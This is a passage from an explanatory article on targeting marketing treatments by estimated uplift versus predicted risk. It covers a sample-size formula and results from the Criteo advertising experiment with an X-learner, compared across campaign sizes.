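The researchers also approximate how many treated people an experiment needs before ranking by estimated effects becomes better than the best ranking by risk:

$$n^* = \frac{K\,\bar w}{\mathrm{Var}(\tau)} \cdot \frac{R^2}{1 - R^2}.$$

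Here $K$ is the number of groups whose effects we estimate separately, $\bar w$ is the average variance of the outcome with treatment, $\mathrm{Var}(\tau)$ is the variance of the true effects, and $R^2$ is the share of that variance that risk explains. With 50 groups, an outcome probability of about 10% and effects with a standard deviation of 2 points, the experiment needs about 11,250 treated people if risk explains half of the variance. If risk explains 95%, it needs about 214,000, even though the effects vary just as much.

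### Fourteen million users of an advertising network

Fernández-Loría and colleagues tested these ideas on data from Criteo, an advertising company that showed ads to a random 85% of about 14 million users. The outcome was whether a user visited the advertiser's website; 4.9% of users shown ads did, compared with 3.8% of the others. The researchers set aside 30% of all users to compare the rankings. From the rest, they used 1.5 million users who weren't shown ads to predict who would visit without ads. To estimate the ads' effects, they added between 1,000 and 8.3 million users who were shown ads.

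The table shows the extra visits per 1,000 users in the whole population when only the top 1% or the top half of a ranking see ads. The effect estimates come from the X-learner, an uplift model suited to experiments with groups of very different sizes.

| Ranking | Top 1% see ads | Top half see ads |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to visit anyway | 0.29 | 10.23 |
| Closest to a 50% chance of visiting | 0.61 | 10.23 |
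| Estimated effect, 1,000 treated users | 0.66 | 8.48 |
| Estimated effect, 1 million | 1.73 | 10.14 |
| Estimated effect, 8.3 million | 1.83 | 10.19 |

For a campaign aimed at the top 1% of users, ranking by estimated effect was clearly better than ranking by predicted visits. With estimates from a large experiment, it achieved nearly three times the value of the best ranking based on predicted visits. For a campaign aimed at the top half, effect estimates brought no detectable gain, even with 8.3 million treated users. There was little left to gain, because showing ads to everyone would bring only about 11 extra visits per 1,000 users. The typical user had a 0.3% chance of visiting without ads, so the bottom half hardly visited with or without them.

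Targeting the 1% of users whose predicted chance of visiting was closest to 50%, rather than the 1% most likely to visit, doubled the number of extra visits. Researchers who used only the most likely visitors as the comparison for targeting by estimated effect would attribute this gain to the effect estimates. In Ascarza's campaigns, however, customers' risk of leaving was almost unrelated to their response, so reordering them by risk would probably have achieved much less.

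Criteo's data concern website visits, and the balance could differ for churn. *A churn prediction dataset from the telecom sector* (2023) notes that none of the four public uplift datasets in a recent benchmark covered churn, and adds one that does, from campaigns by Orange Belgium.

The number of people a company plans to treat also determines how large its experiment must be. In the Criteo data, the X-learner beat the best ranking by predicted visits with 3,000 treated users when the top 10% saw ads, but it needed about 300,000 when the top 25% saw them. A company that tests both rankings only on its top 10% could therefore choose the worse one for a broader campaign.
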